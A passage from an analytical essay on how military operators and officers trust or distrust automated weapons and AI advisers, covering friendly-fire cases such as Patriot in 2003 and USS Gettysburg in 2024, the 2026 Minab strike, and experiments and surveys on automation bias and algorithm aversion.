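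Tests repeatedly showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not include these warnings. An Army inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

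Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a machine run by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its setting. On this view, requiring a person's approval would have changed little in 2003 without better training. The Army later revised its training.

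Hawley is not an entirely neutral witness, because he argued for caution in 1992 and was ignored. But his warning came eleven years before the shootdowns, so it is hard to dismiss as hindsight. A senior warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper predicted everything that happened.

Uncritical trust in the machine explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false label within a few seconds, as its training encouraged. But even a sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against, because it had no link to the battalion and received no IFF reply from the jet. When the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders no longer fully trusted the machine, and the battalion officer's mistake was about which mode the batteries were in. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping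 the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair.

Operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and Hawley thinks such attacks clearly require a high level of automation. Hawley therefore does not recommend distrust of the machine as a general rule. This is consistent with the argument for changing the machine's authority according to the threat.

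### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a friendly-fire shootdown in the Red Sea. In December 2024, after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

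In an investigation released a year later, the Navy attributed the mistake partly to too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, and partly to a lack of "forceful backup", its term for sailors speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. On the Vincennes, too, a sound objection had failed to change the captain's mind.

The captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire, so this was a failure under operator approval. The crew had mistaken the jets for missiles, and a rule to fire automatically on missiles would have spared the jets only if Aegis had classified them correctly.

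### The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

Much less is public about the most serious recent case, which involved software that recommends targets. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using the Pentagon's Maven software, which Palantir supplies. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites American officials who blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

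Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike and said a person makes the final decision.

If old intelligence was the cause, a human reviewer using the same files could have approved the strike with or without AI. If reviewers ignored a warning because the software's output seemed certain, the strike would be a case of automation bias, much like the Tornado case. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

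Maven reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. But many teams could have worked at once, and some could have prepared their targets weeks earlier, so we can't tell from this pace how long anyone spent checking the school either.

### What a handful of failures can show

The public record leaves out most cases in which people or machines judged well, and many near misses. Investigators reconstructed the seven minutes of the Vincennes incident in detail because 290 people died. Nobody publishes a comparable study when a crew fires correctly, or when an operator doubts a label, waits and sees it change to "friend". Hawley mentions stories of Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, but because it hit none, the Army became more confident in the system.

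Estimates of Patriot's error rate in Iraq are very uncertain. Hawley puts its friendly-fire rate at 18 percent, or two of the 11 engagements by American units. If those 11 are treated as independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. Over 41,000 friendly flights, the same two shootdowns put the risk to a pilot at about one in 20,000 per flight. Neither rate can be compared with one for human judgement, because nobody has measured that in the same conditions.

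A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if none of the USS Carney's 51 engagements in the Red Sea was a mistake, a crew that fired wrongly in one engagement out of 18 on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same record.

Friendly-fire inquiries also leave out failures to engage real threats, so judging by them alone makes holding fire look safer than it is. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept a Scud because of a software fault that made its calculations less accurate the longer it ran, according to a General Accounting Office report quoted in the AI Incident Database. A crew waiting for that system to raise an alarm would not have received one.

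The 2003 shootdowns fit the prediction that mistakes cluster where the machine's setting does not suit the traffic. But Patriot spent nearly the whole campaign in such traffic, so any mistakes it made were likely to happen there. A fair test would need its record in a heavy raid with few friendly aircraft nearby, and the campaign included no such raid.

A single failure can still disprove a general claim. The Vincennes case shows that a person's approval does not guarantee a better decision, and the Tornado case shows that it is not always safe to act on a missile label. Failures also reveal faults that can be fixed without knowing how often those faults occur. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at putting altitude on Aegis's large screens and at making the IFF unit follow the aircraft an operator has selected, and both ideas made sense after one accident.

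Comparing people with machines requires knowing how often crews overruled a correct label and how often they accepted a wrong one. The services could count both by analysing recordings of ordinary engagements and false alarms, as was done with the tapes that exposed the Vincennes's mistake. Those tapes recorded the operators' console actions as well as the tracks.

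## Do military personnel follow machine advice too readily or too seldom?

In an experiment, the researcher knows every right answer and decides when the machine will be wrong, and so can count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Combat records lack these counts. Several recent experiments have used military tasks. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they count the two mistakes in different ways.

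### When it makes sense to follow advice

Suppose an operator who sorts aircraft into friends and enemies is right a share a of the time, an adviser is right a share b of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right. If friends and enemies are equally common, the odds that it is the adviser are

b(1 − a) / [a(1 − b)]

These odds are better than even whenever b is greater than a. An operator who is right 75 percent of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, because the odds are three to one in the adviser's favour, but should ignore an adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time. An operator who accepts advice that turns out to be wrong may therefore have made a sensible choice rather than shown automation bias.

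In the largest of the experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants first did five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft. After most answers they received a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description.

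People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. In about half of all rounds with advice, the adviser agreed with them and gave them no reason to change, so they must have switched nearly half the time when it disagreed. Their average practice score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most of them had good reason to accept help from any adviser they thought competent.

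In some respects, participants used the advice sensibly. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18 percent of the time, while those who had got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time. The best performers also changed their answer more often for a tested AI (about 20 percent of the time) than for an untested one (16 percent). Across the whole sample, people followed a well-tested human most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed an algorithm more often than a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who could easily make a human mistake.

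### Whether knowing about AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn expected to find a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would trust it too much because they have seen what it can do but not where it fails, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. To test this, they scored each participant from 0 to 1 on an index of "AI background", which combined a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience of programming and of AI products.

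As expected, in the study's statistical model, the chance that someone changes an answer on the AI's advice rises from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 percent, then falls to 16 percent at the top.

The fall is probably real, but it is less certain than the rise, and its size is unclear. The model's coefficients appear to give 16 percent only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19 percent, almost the same as for a person with no AI background. The modelled curve peaks at about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so a small minority determines how steeply it falls. The simple averages, without the model, peak earlier, then fall and level off.

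The curve also combines good and bad changes of mind, but a chart in the study's appendix separates them. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, because it shows that people with more AI background were better at choosing which answers to change, not just that they changed fewer.

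A later experiment fits the curve badly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 future Army officers, all cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the index, almost exactly where the modelled curve peaks, so they should have been unusually easy to sway. They were much harder to sway than young civilians with less AI background, for reasons the index did not capture. Across individuals, after adjusting for other differences, AI background had no clear connection with accepting the AI's wrong advice.

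### How often people accept wrong advice

The civilians in this comparison were 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Kahn and colleagues looked at the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check an answer against a guide to the aircraft's features. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials (20 of 516), and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592).

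The study also gives a second pair of figures, 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians, after adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. These are about twice as high as the first pair mainly because they count only trials in which the advice was wrong, of which the analysis used 870 across both groups. The first pair divides the mistakes by all the trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. Halving the number of trials in the first calculation, without any adjustment, gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent.

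Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians. But the cadets made only 20 such mistakes in total, and the groups differed in several ways that could have produced the gap. The cadets had been right 77 percent of the time in practice, against 52 percent for the civilians, and someone who can recognise the aircraft needs less advice. The study adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. It does not adjust for nationality, although the cadets were all at an American academy and the civilians came from nine countries.

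Another difficulty is that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the difference that matters is the cadets' training. The first point is true of identifying the pictures, but the experiment measures what people do with an AI's advice, and three years of hearing about chatbots, or using them, could have changed that in either direction. The last point assumes what the comparison is supposed to test. Testing a new group of civilians in 2025 would have shown whether the dates mattered.

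Training is still a plausible explanation. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was well tested than when it was still in testing, which is what a well-calibrated officer should do. The civilians made almost no distinction. But every cadet had received some of this training, so the study had no untrained cadets for comparison, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. People who choose a military academy may already be more careful or more confident than other students. The 236 cadets were also volunteers, about 45 percent of those invited by the course director, and received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Testing cadets before and after a course on AI, alongside others who had yet to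 take it, would show the effect of training much better.

People gave in to advice far more often in an experiment that offered them nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or ally, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A humanlike robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

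The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their decision about whether to kill went against their first identification 61.9 percent of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. These figures imply that they gave up a right answer about 53 percent of the time and a wrong one about 72 percent of the time. So they still made some use of their memory rather than deferring blindly, but not enough to make up for the robot's interference.

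Participants also had some sense of their own uncertainty. Those who resisted the robot's advice had rated their confidence in their first answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who followed it. Following the advice did not make them more confident. People who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to follow it, but its physical presence made no difference.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but Holbrook and colleagues never told them which answers were right, so participants could not learn that the robot's advice was worthless. The experiment also had no human adviser. People might have given way just as often to a confident colleague, in which case the result would show that they defer too readily to advice in general, not to machines in particular. The task also tests memory for symbols shown briefly, and Holbrook and colleagues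 say they did not intend it to model real targeting.

The two experiments look less far apart when the mistakes are counted in the same way:

| Group | Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials with machine advice | As a share of trials with wrong advice | As a share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | 8.3% | About 11% |
| Comparable civilians | 9.0% | 18.2% | About 35% |
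| Holbrook's participants | About 19% | About 38% | About 53% |

The last column matters most because it covers the only cases in which the advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Its figures for the cadets and civilians are rough estimates that assume their first answers were as accurate as their practice answers. On the same measure, the rate for Holbrook's participants is about five times the cadets' rate. Comparing the 53 percent for Holbrook's participants with the cadets' 3.9 percent, which are different measures, would make the difference look nearly 14-fold.

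All these figures concern errors of commission. The West Point experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only when they received advice. The flight-simulator study had only 25 pilots, but it is still better evidence about omissions.

### Whether people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 percent. If these figures are right, algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and whatever made the cadets resist bad advice did little to increase their acceptance of good advice.

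These figures are hard to believe. They are also shares of all the trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516. The cadets' 229 rejections would mean they turned down almost nine in ten correct suggestions. To do that, they would have had to start with the wrong answer nearly every time the advice was right, on a task they had got right 77 percent of the time in practice.

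The most likely explanation is that the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Most of the recorded aversion would then be agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem, which is that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would count only the trials in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. Until someone publishes that count, the West Point study is reasonable evidence about automation bias but very weak evidence about aversion.

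*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) provides better evidence of aversion. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. Participants judged intelligence from either AI or human analysts about simulated targets (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

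*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to do a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and warns that this is one study with clear limits.

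The sample is a great strength because it consists of military personnel and is many times larger than the sample of West Point cadets. The participants also worked with a copy of a system that armed forces really use. But the comparison shows only whether people trust the machine less than they trust human analysts, not whether they trust either too much. In a hypothetical case, officers might approve 85 percent of the strikes that analysts recommended and 75 percent of those that the AI recommended, when only half of each deserved approval. They would show aversion to the AI relative to the analysts but still approve far too many of its targets. Refusing a strike that might kill many civilians may also be the right decision, whoever recommended it.

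Fuller information may make people less averse to AI advice without making them better at judging it. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features, which display the grounds for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful decisions. A reader's comment there adds that the scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data, which is promising because source data give an officer something to check. But aversion could also fall if people simply approved more of the AI's targets, good and bad alike. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

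The Israeli result also seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli personnel approved Lavender's targets in Gaza after about twenty seconds each. But people in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and no commander is pressing them for more targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of operators with only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept. An officer who approved a weak recommendation under such a policy might have been following orders despite having little trust in the software.

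Even if strong algorithm aversion makes officers cautious about individual targets, it may not reduce the number of strikes, because an AI system can produce targets much faster than people can. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the first and only 40 percent of the second, they would approve 80 targets a year from the human-led process and 7,300 from the AI system.

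### Why some people ignore the machine altogether

An Australian experiment found neither bias towards machine advice nor aversion to it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner who uses a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian Army Journal). Each watched 12 video clips of about twenty seconds, in which a stranger approached the team carrying an object that could be a rifle or a camera or, in other clips, a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but had orders to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

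Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels, like those of object-recognition software, that identified what was on the screen, sometimes incorrectly. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the trainees fired. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

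With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 972 decisions were split evenly between correct labels, incorrect labels and no label, the margin of error on the difference between any two conditions would be up to about 8 percentage points, even if every decision were independent. The experiment might therefore not have detected an effect as serious as false labels making one soldier in twenty shoot a civilian.

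Ignoring the labels does not amount to aversion either. The label "rifle" adds little for someone who can see the rifle. It also identifies an object without recommending a shot, whereas the software in the Israeli study recommended a target and Holbrook's robot assessed whether the target was an enemy. The trainees still had to judge the stranger's intent, which the labels did not indicate.

### What an operator can check

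The experiments are easier to reconcile if people rely on a machine mainly when they cannot check its advice themselves. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, and the labels had no visible effect on them. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and most resisted wrong advice. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and they deferred to the machine more often than not. Horowitz and Kahn found the same tendency within a single experiment. People changed their answer on the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one of the aircraft's features was completely hidden, than in the easier ones.

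That is a small effect, and the studies differed in so many other ways that the pattern is only a good guess. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft than the civilians who saw the same pictures, so skill varied along with the evidence. Holbrook's robot spoke and gestured, while the other advisers were text or labels on a screen, and Holbrook's participants were not a military sample.

If the guess is right, air-defence operators are among the people most likely to follow a machine that is wrong, because it supplies most of what they see. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to its battalion and no IFF reply from the jet, so it was in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. The Vincennes crew was better off because it could check an altitude display. An officer reviewing a planned strike on a building has more evidence, such as imagery and reports from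 other sources, and is more like the Israeli personnel who received fuller information.

Caution also carries different risks in the two jobs. In the Israeli experiments, an officer with doubts could withhold approval, and the worst immediate result was that a target escaped. An air-defence crew that withholds approval may be hit by the missile. The reluctance that Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found when civilians were at risk might therefore be much weaker in a crew that believed it was under attack. Holbrook's participants showed some of the same reluctance to kill, since those who had first identified an ally were less likely to reverse their identification than those who had first identified an enemy, but they too were in no danger. None of these experiments can show how fear affects such decisions, and only some of them limited the time people had to answer.

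The laboratory machines were also much less accurate than real ones. Holbrook's robot and the adviser in the aircraft task were right about half the time, while fielded systems may be right in nearly every case. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' test took a median of 12 minutes, while a crew that has watched Aegis classify contacts correctly for six months has had far longer to stop checking. The cadets' low rate of mistakes may therefore understate how often they would make them at the end of a deployment.

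The experiments also kept the mix of friends and enemies roughly steady. Half of Holbrook's symbols marked enemies, and the stranger in the Australian videos carried a weapon in half of the scenarios. A real crew would see that mix change sharply between a peacetime patrol and a raid. Researchers could test how people adapt by showing them a long run of harmless contacts and then, without warning, mostly hostile ones. Some participants would probably keep dismissing alarms after the alarms had become reliable, and others might start trusting every alarm, including false ones, at the first real attack.

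## What makes officers, ground troops and aircrew trust a machine

Most participants in those experiments were new to the machine that advised them. Senior officers who decide how much authority to give a weapon have had years to form opinions about machines, and some soldiers have worked with armed robots in the field. Their answers to a researcher express stated trust, which may differ from the trust they build by using a machine. Both may differ from reliance, which Kahn and colleagues measured at West Point.

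### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services draw their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Lushenko (2024) reported nearly 100 usable responses in an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Whether these officers trust AI depends on what the AI does and how well, so Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that vary in many ways at once. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. They then read a description of the technology and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). One description might be of an unregulated, fully autonomous system for air strikes that is moderately precise. The next might be of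 a very precise system that gathers intelligence under partial human control.

The descriptions covered nine attributes: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other countries used the technology. Each officer rated nine descriptions, which produced over 800 ratings. A computer chose the details at random, so the fully autonomous systems had, on average, about the same precision and civilian casualties as the rest. If officers rated them lower, autonomy was probably the reason.

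The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating, converted from the study's 0-to-1 scale into points on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.4 |
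| International regulation | No regulation | +0.4 |
| Gathering intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.2 |

The platform made no clear difference to trust, and neither did which other countries used the technology, even when they included China or Russia. Trust fell especially sharply when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. But the officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with a person, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

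Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but the averages suggest a milder view. Fully autonomous systems scored about 3.4 out of 5 for trust, slightly above neutral, and systems with shared control scored 3.7. Some officers were much more negative, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, but they trusted systems under international and American regulation almost equally. Most of the increase in trust seems to come from having some outside rules, whoever sets them.

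The largest effect in the table is of limited use for predicting how operators would behave. Officers read descriptions that included how many civilians the technology had killed, which nobody knows when deciding whether to fire. An officer who rates a system poorly after reading that it killed hundreds of people is partly judging the result. The ratings for precision and autonomy are more useful, because a crew can know both in advance.

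A high accuracy rate can mislead when few contacts are hostile. One officer wanted strike systems that operate without a human to be more than 95 percent accurate. If one contact in 100 is hostile, and a system catches 95 percent of enemies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, about 84 percent of its alarms will be false.

The study presents its results as evidence about AI that advises on strategy, but the officers read descriptions of a technology that Army forces use in a war, and none of these mentioned strategic advice. The Brookings article says the same survey is about the battlefield, which fits the descriptions better. Every description was set in a major war, so the survey cannot show whether officers would trust the same machine differently in peacetime.

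The answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Officers who have since used AI targeting software in the war on Iran may have become more trusting or less.

### Approving a system without trusting it

In the same month, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two colleges, this time asking officers separately how much they trusted a technology and how much they supported it. The scenarios varied in whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether people or machines oversaw it (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). A comparison group read a scenario that specified neither.

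The officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the comparison group. With human oversight, their trust in strategic AI was 10.5 percent below that group. They supported AI most when it made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support systems they do not trust because military leaders have promoted AI as decisive.

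A less worrying explanation is that an officer can sensibly approve a machine that makes mistakes if the alternative is worse. A captain may have doubts about the Phalanx gun and still want it switched on when a missile is a mile away. The survey cannot distinguish this kind of judgement from obedience, but the difference matters to doctrine because a captain who has weighed the risks will probably know better when to turn the gun off than one who is following fashion.

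Younger people seem to trust AI more. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. According to Lushenko's Brookings article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

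It would be worrying if they acted on those answers, since junior officers are more likely than colonels to be at the console. But when the West Point cadets had a task to do, they clearly favoured well-tested advisers. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different cadets doing different things. Still, people may forgive inaccuracy in an imaginary machine more easily than in one that could make them give a wrong answer.

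Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote about this generation in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). In the podcast, Lushenko says their research shows that cadets can learn to trust AI that directs people in battle. To show that, a study would have to measure the same cadets before and after training. Sparrow cautions that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

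Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, the officers' attitudes depended on largely the same factors as those of the Americans. That makes it less likely that the American results are peculiar to the US war colleges, though officers in the two countries could weigh the same factors and still trust AI to different degrees.

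*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) argues that the hardest part of building trust lies in the organisation around the machine, including its command structure, culture and training. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on interviews with experts and users. The officers' interest in regulation fits this argument. If they trust a machine partly because of the rules around it, improving its accuracy will not be enough to earn their trust.

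### Troops who call in air strikes

Ground troops have a more personal interest in the question, because a mistake by the aircraft above could kill them. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe their survey of about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes, and joint fires observers, who help by locating targets. The survey ran from 2014 to early 2015 and asked whether they would prefer a drone or an aircraft with a pilot on board in various situations.

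Survey respondents generally preferred the piloted aircraft, most strongly when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90 percent chose it in those scenarios, according to an earlier article on the survey quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). Some wanted a pilot who shared the danger.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller might believe that a drone could hit the target and still ask for a pilot overhead. They expected experience to close this gap, but found little sign that it did. Having served in Iraq or Afghanistan made no significant difference, nor did having directed an armed drone in combat. Support for drones was about twice as high among those who had talked to drone crews more than average, but this could have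 been chance (p = 0.11).

Critics offered simpler explanations. Askonas and Howard, in War on the Rocks, suggested that the respondents had little experience of drones. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes and other flights they had directed involved one. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, pointed to the drone's camera, which gives its crew a sharp but narrow view. A pilot in a cockpit can look around, which helps in a confused fight where friendly troops are close. If the camera explains the preference, the troops were making a sound judgement about equipment, and a camera with a wider view could change their minds.

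Anderson and colleagues, who include senior drone pilots, answered with combat records. In the battle for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them. Some landed within 25 metres. In the Syrian town of Manbij, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes. A Hellfire has a smaller warhead than the bombs that fighter jets usually carry, so it can be safer to use near friendly troops.

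These records show that controllers were willing to use drones in the situation where most respondents had said they preferred a pilot. That willingness is not evidence that they preferred drones, because the choice also depended on which aircraft were available and what they carried. Across the Middle East, Predators and Reapers flew about a third of the US Air Force's sorties but carried out only 7 percent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. They contributed far more often by finding targets for other aircraft. Their small share of strikes could reflect the reluctance about lethal use that Lushenko found, or just that a fighter carries more bombs.

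The pilots had an interest in defending their aircraft, but some of their complaints about the survey are sound. Joint fires observers are not certified to direct air strikes, so part of the sample answered questions about a job they did not do. About half of the Marine Corps's controllers were aircrew from piloted aircraft, who might well favour that kind of aircraft.

Anderson and colleagues also point out that a Reaper has a human crew, who talk to the controller by radio much as a fighter pilot does. The survey therefore measured trust in distant people more than trust in a machine's judgement. It suggests that troops in danger want somebody nearby who shares the risk, but it cannot show how they would feel about software that picks the target.

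### Soldiers who have worked with armed robots

More recent studies have asked soldiers about machines that do more of the work themselves. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reported on a survey that found frontline personnel already apprehensive about robots.

That year the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. Crews in an ordinary vehicle worked with uncrewed ones in live gunnery and field exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the crews often shot well enough to meet the Army's gunnery standards. Yet they rated their trust as low to moderate, did many tasks by hand that the technology could have done, and were slow to adopt it despite substantial training.

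Here the crews' stated trust agrees with their reliance on the automation, which makes the result more convincing than either measure alone. It is still unclear whether they were too suspicious. Brewer and colleagues note that the technology was new to the crews and early in its development, so working by hand may have been wise. Distinguishing caution from algorithm aversion would require comparing the crews' manual results with the automation's on the same tasks.

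Army researchers later questioned soldiers at several exercises, and online, between December 2023 and September 2024. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the soldiers welcomed armed robots to increase their unit's firepower and chances of survival, but did not see them as teammates. Their views on lethal autonomy ranged from total refusal to letting AI identify and attack targets by itself. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a set of slides by Mezzacappa (2025), adds that soldiers wanted emergency stops and a clear display of what the machine was doing, and that one asked the designers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They also preferred joysticks to voice commands, which they thought would fail in the noise of battle.

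Twenty-two soldiers also said how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its output. Their answers averaged 70 to 80 percent. Under the firing rule from the case for variable authority, someone who needs 75 percent confidence treats a wrong shot as three times as bad as a missed threat. Someone who needs 90 percent treats it as nine times as bad, and someone who needs 95 percent treats it as 19 times as bad.

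In written answers to a different questionnaire, soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent with no chance of friendly fire, which could be guaranteed only by never firing. The lower figures covered several stages of an attack, though, and it makes sense to require less certainty for tracking a target than for shooting at it. A reported confidence of 75 percent is useful only if the machine is right three times out of four when it reports that figure, which may stop being true when the mix of friends and enemies changes.

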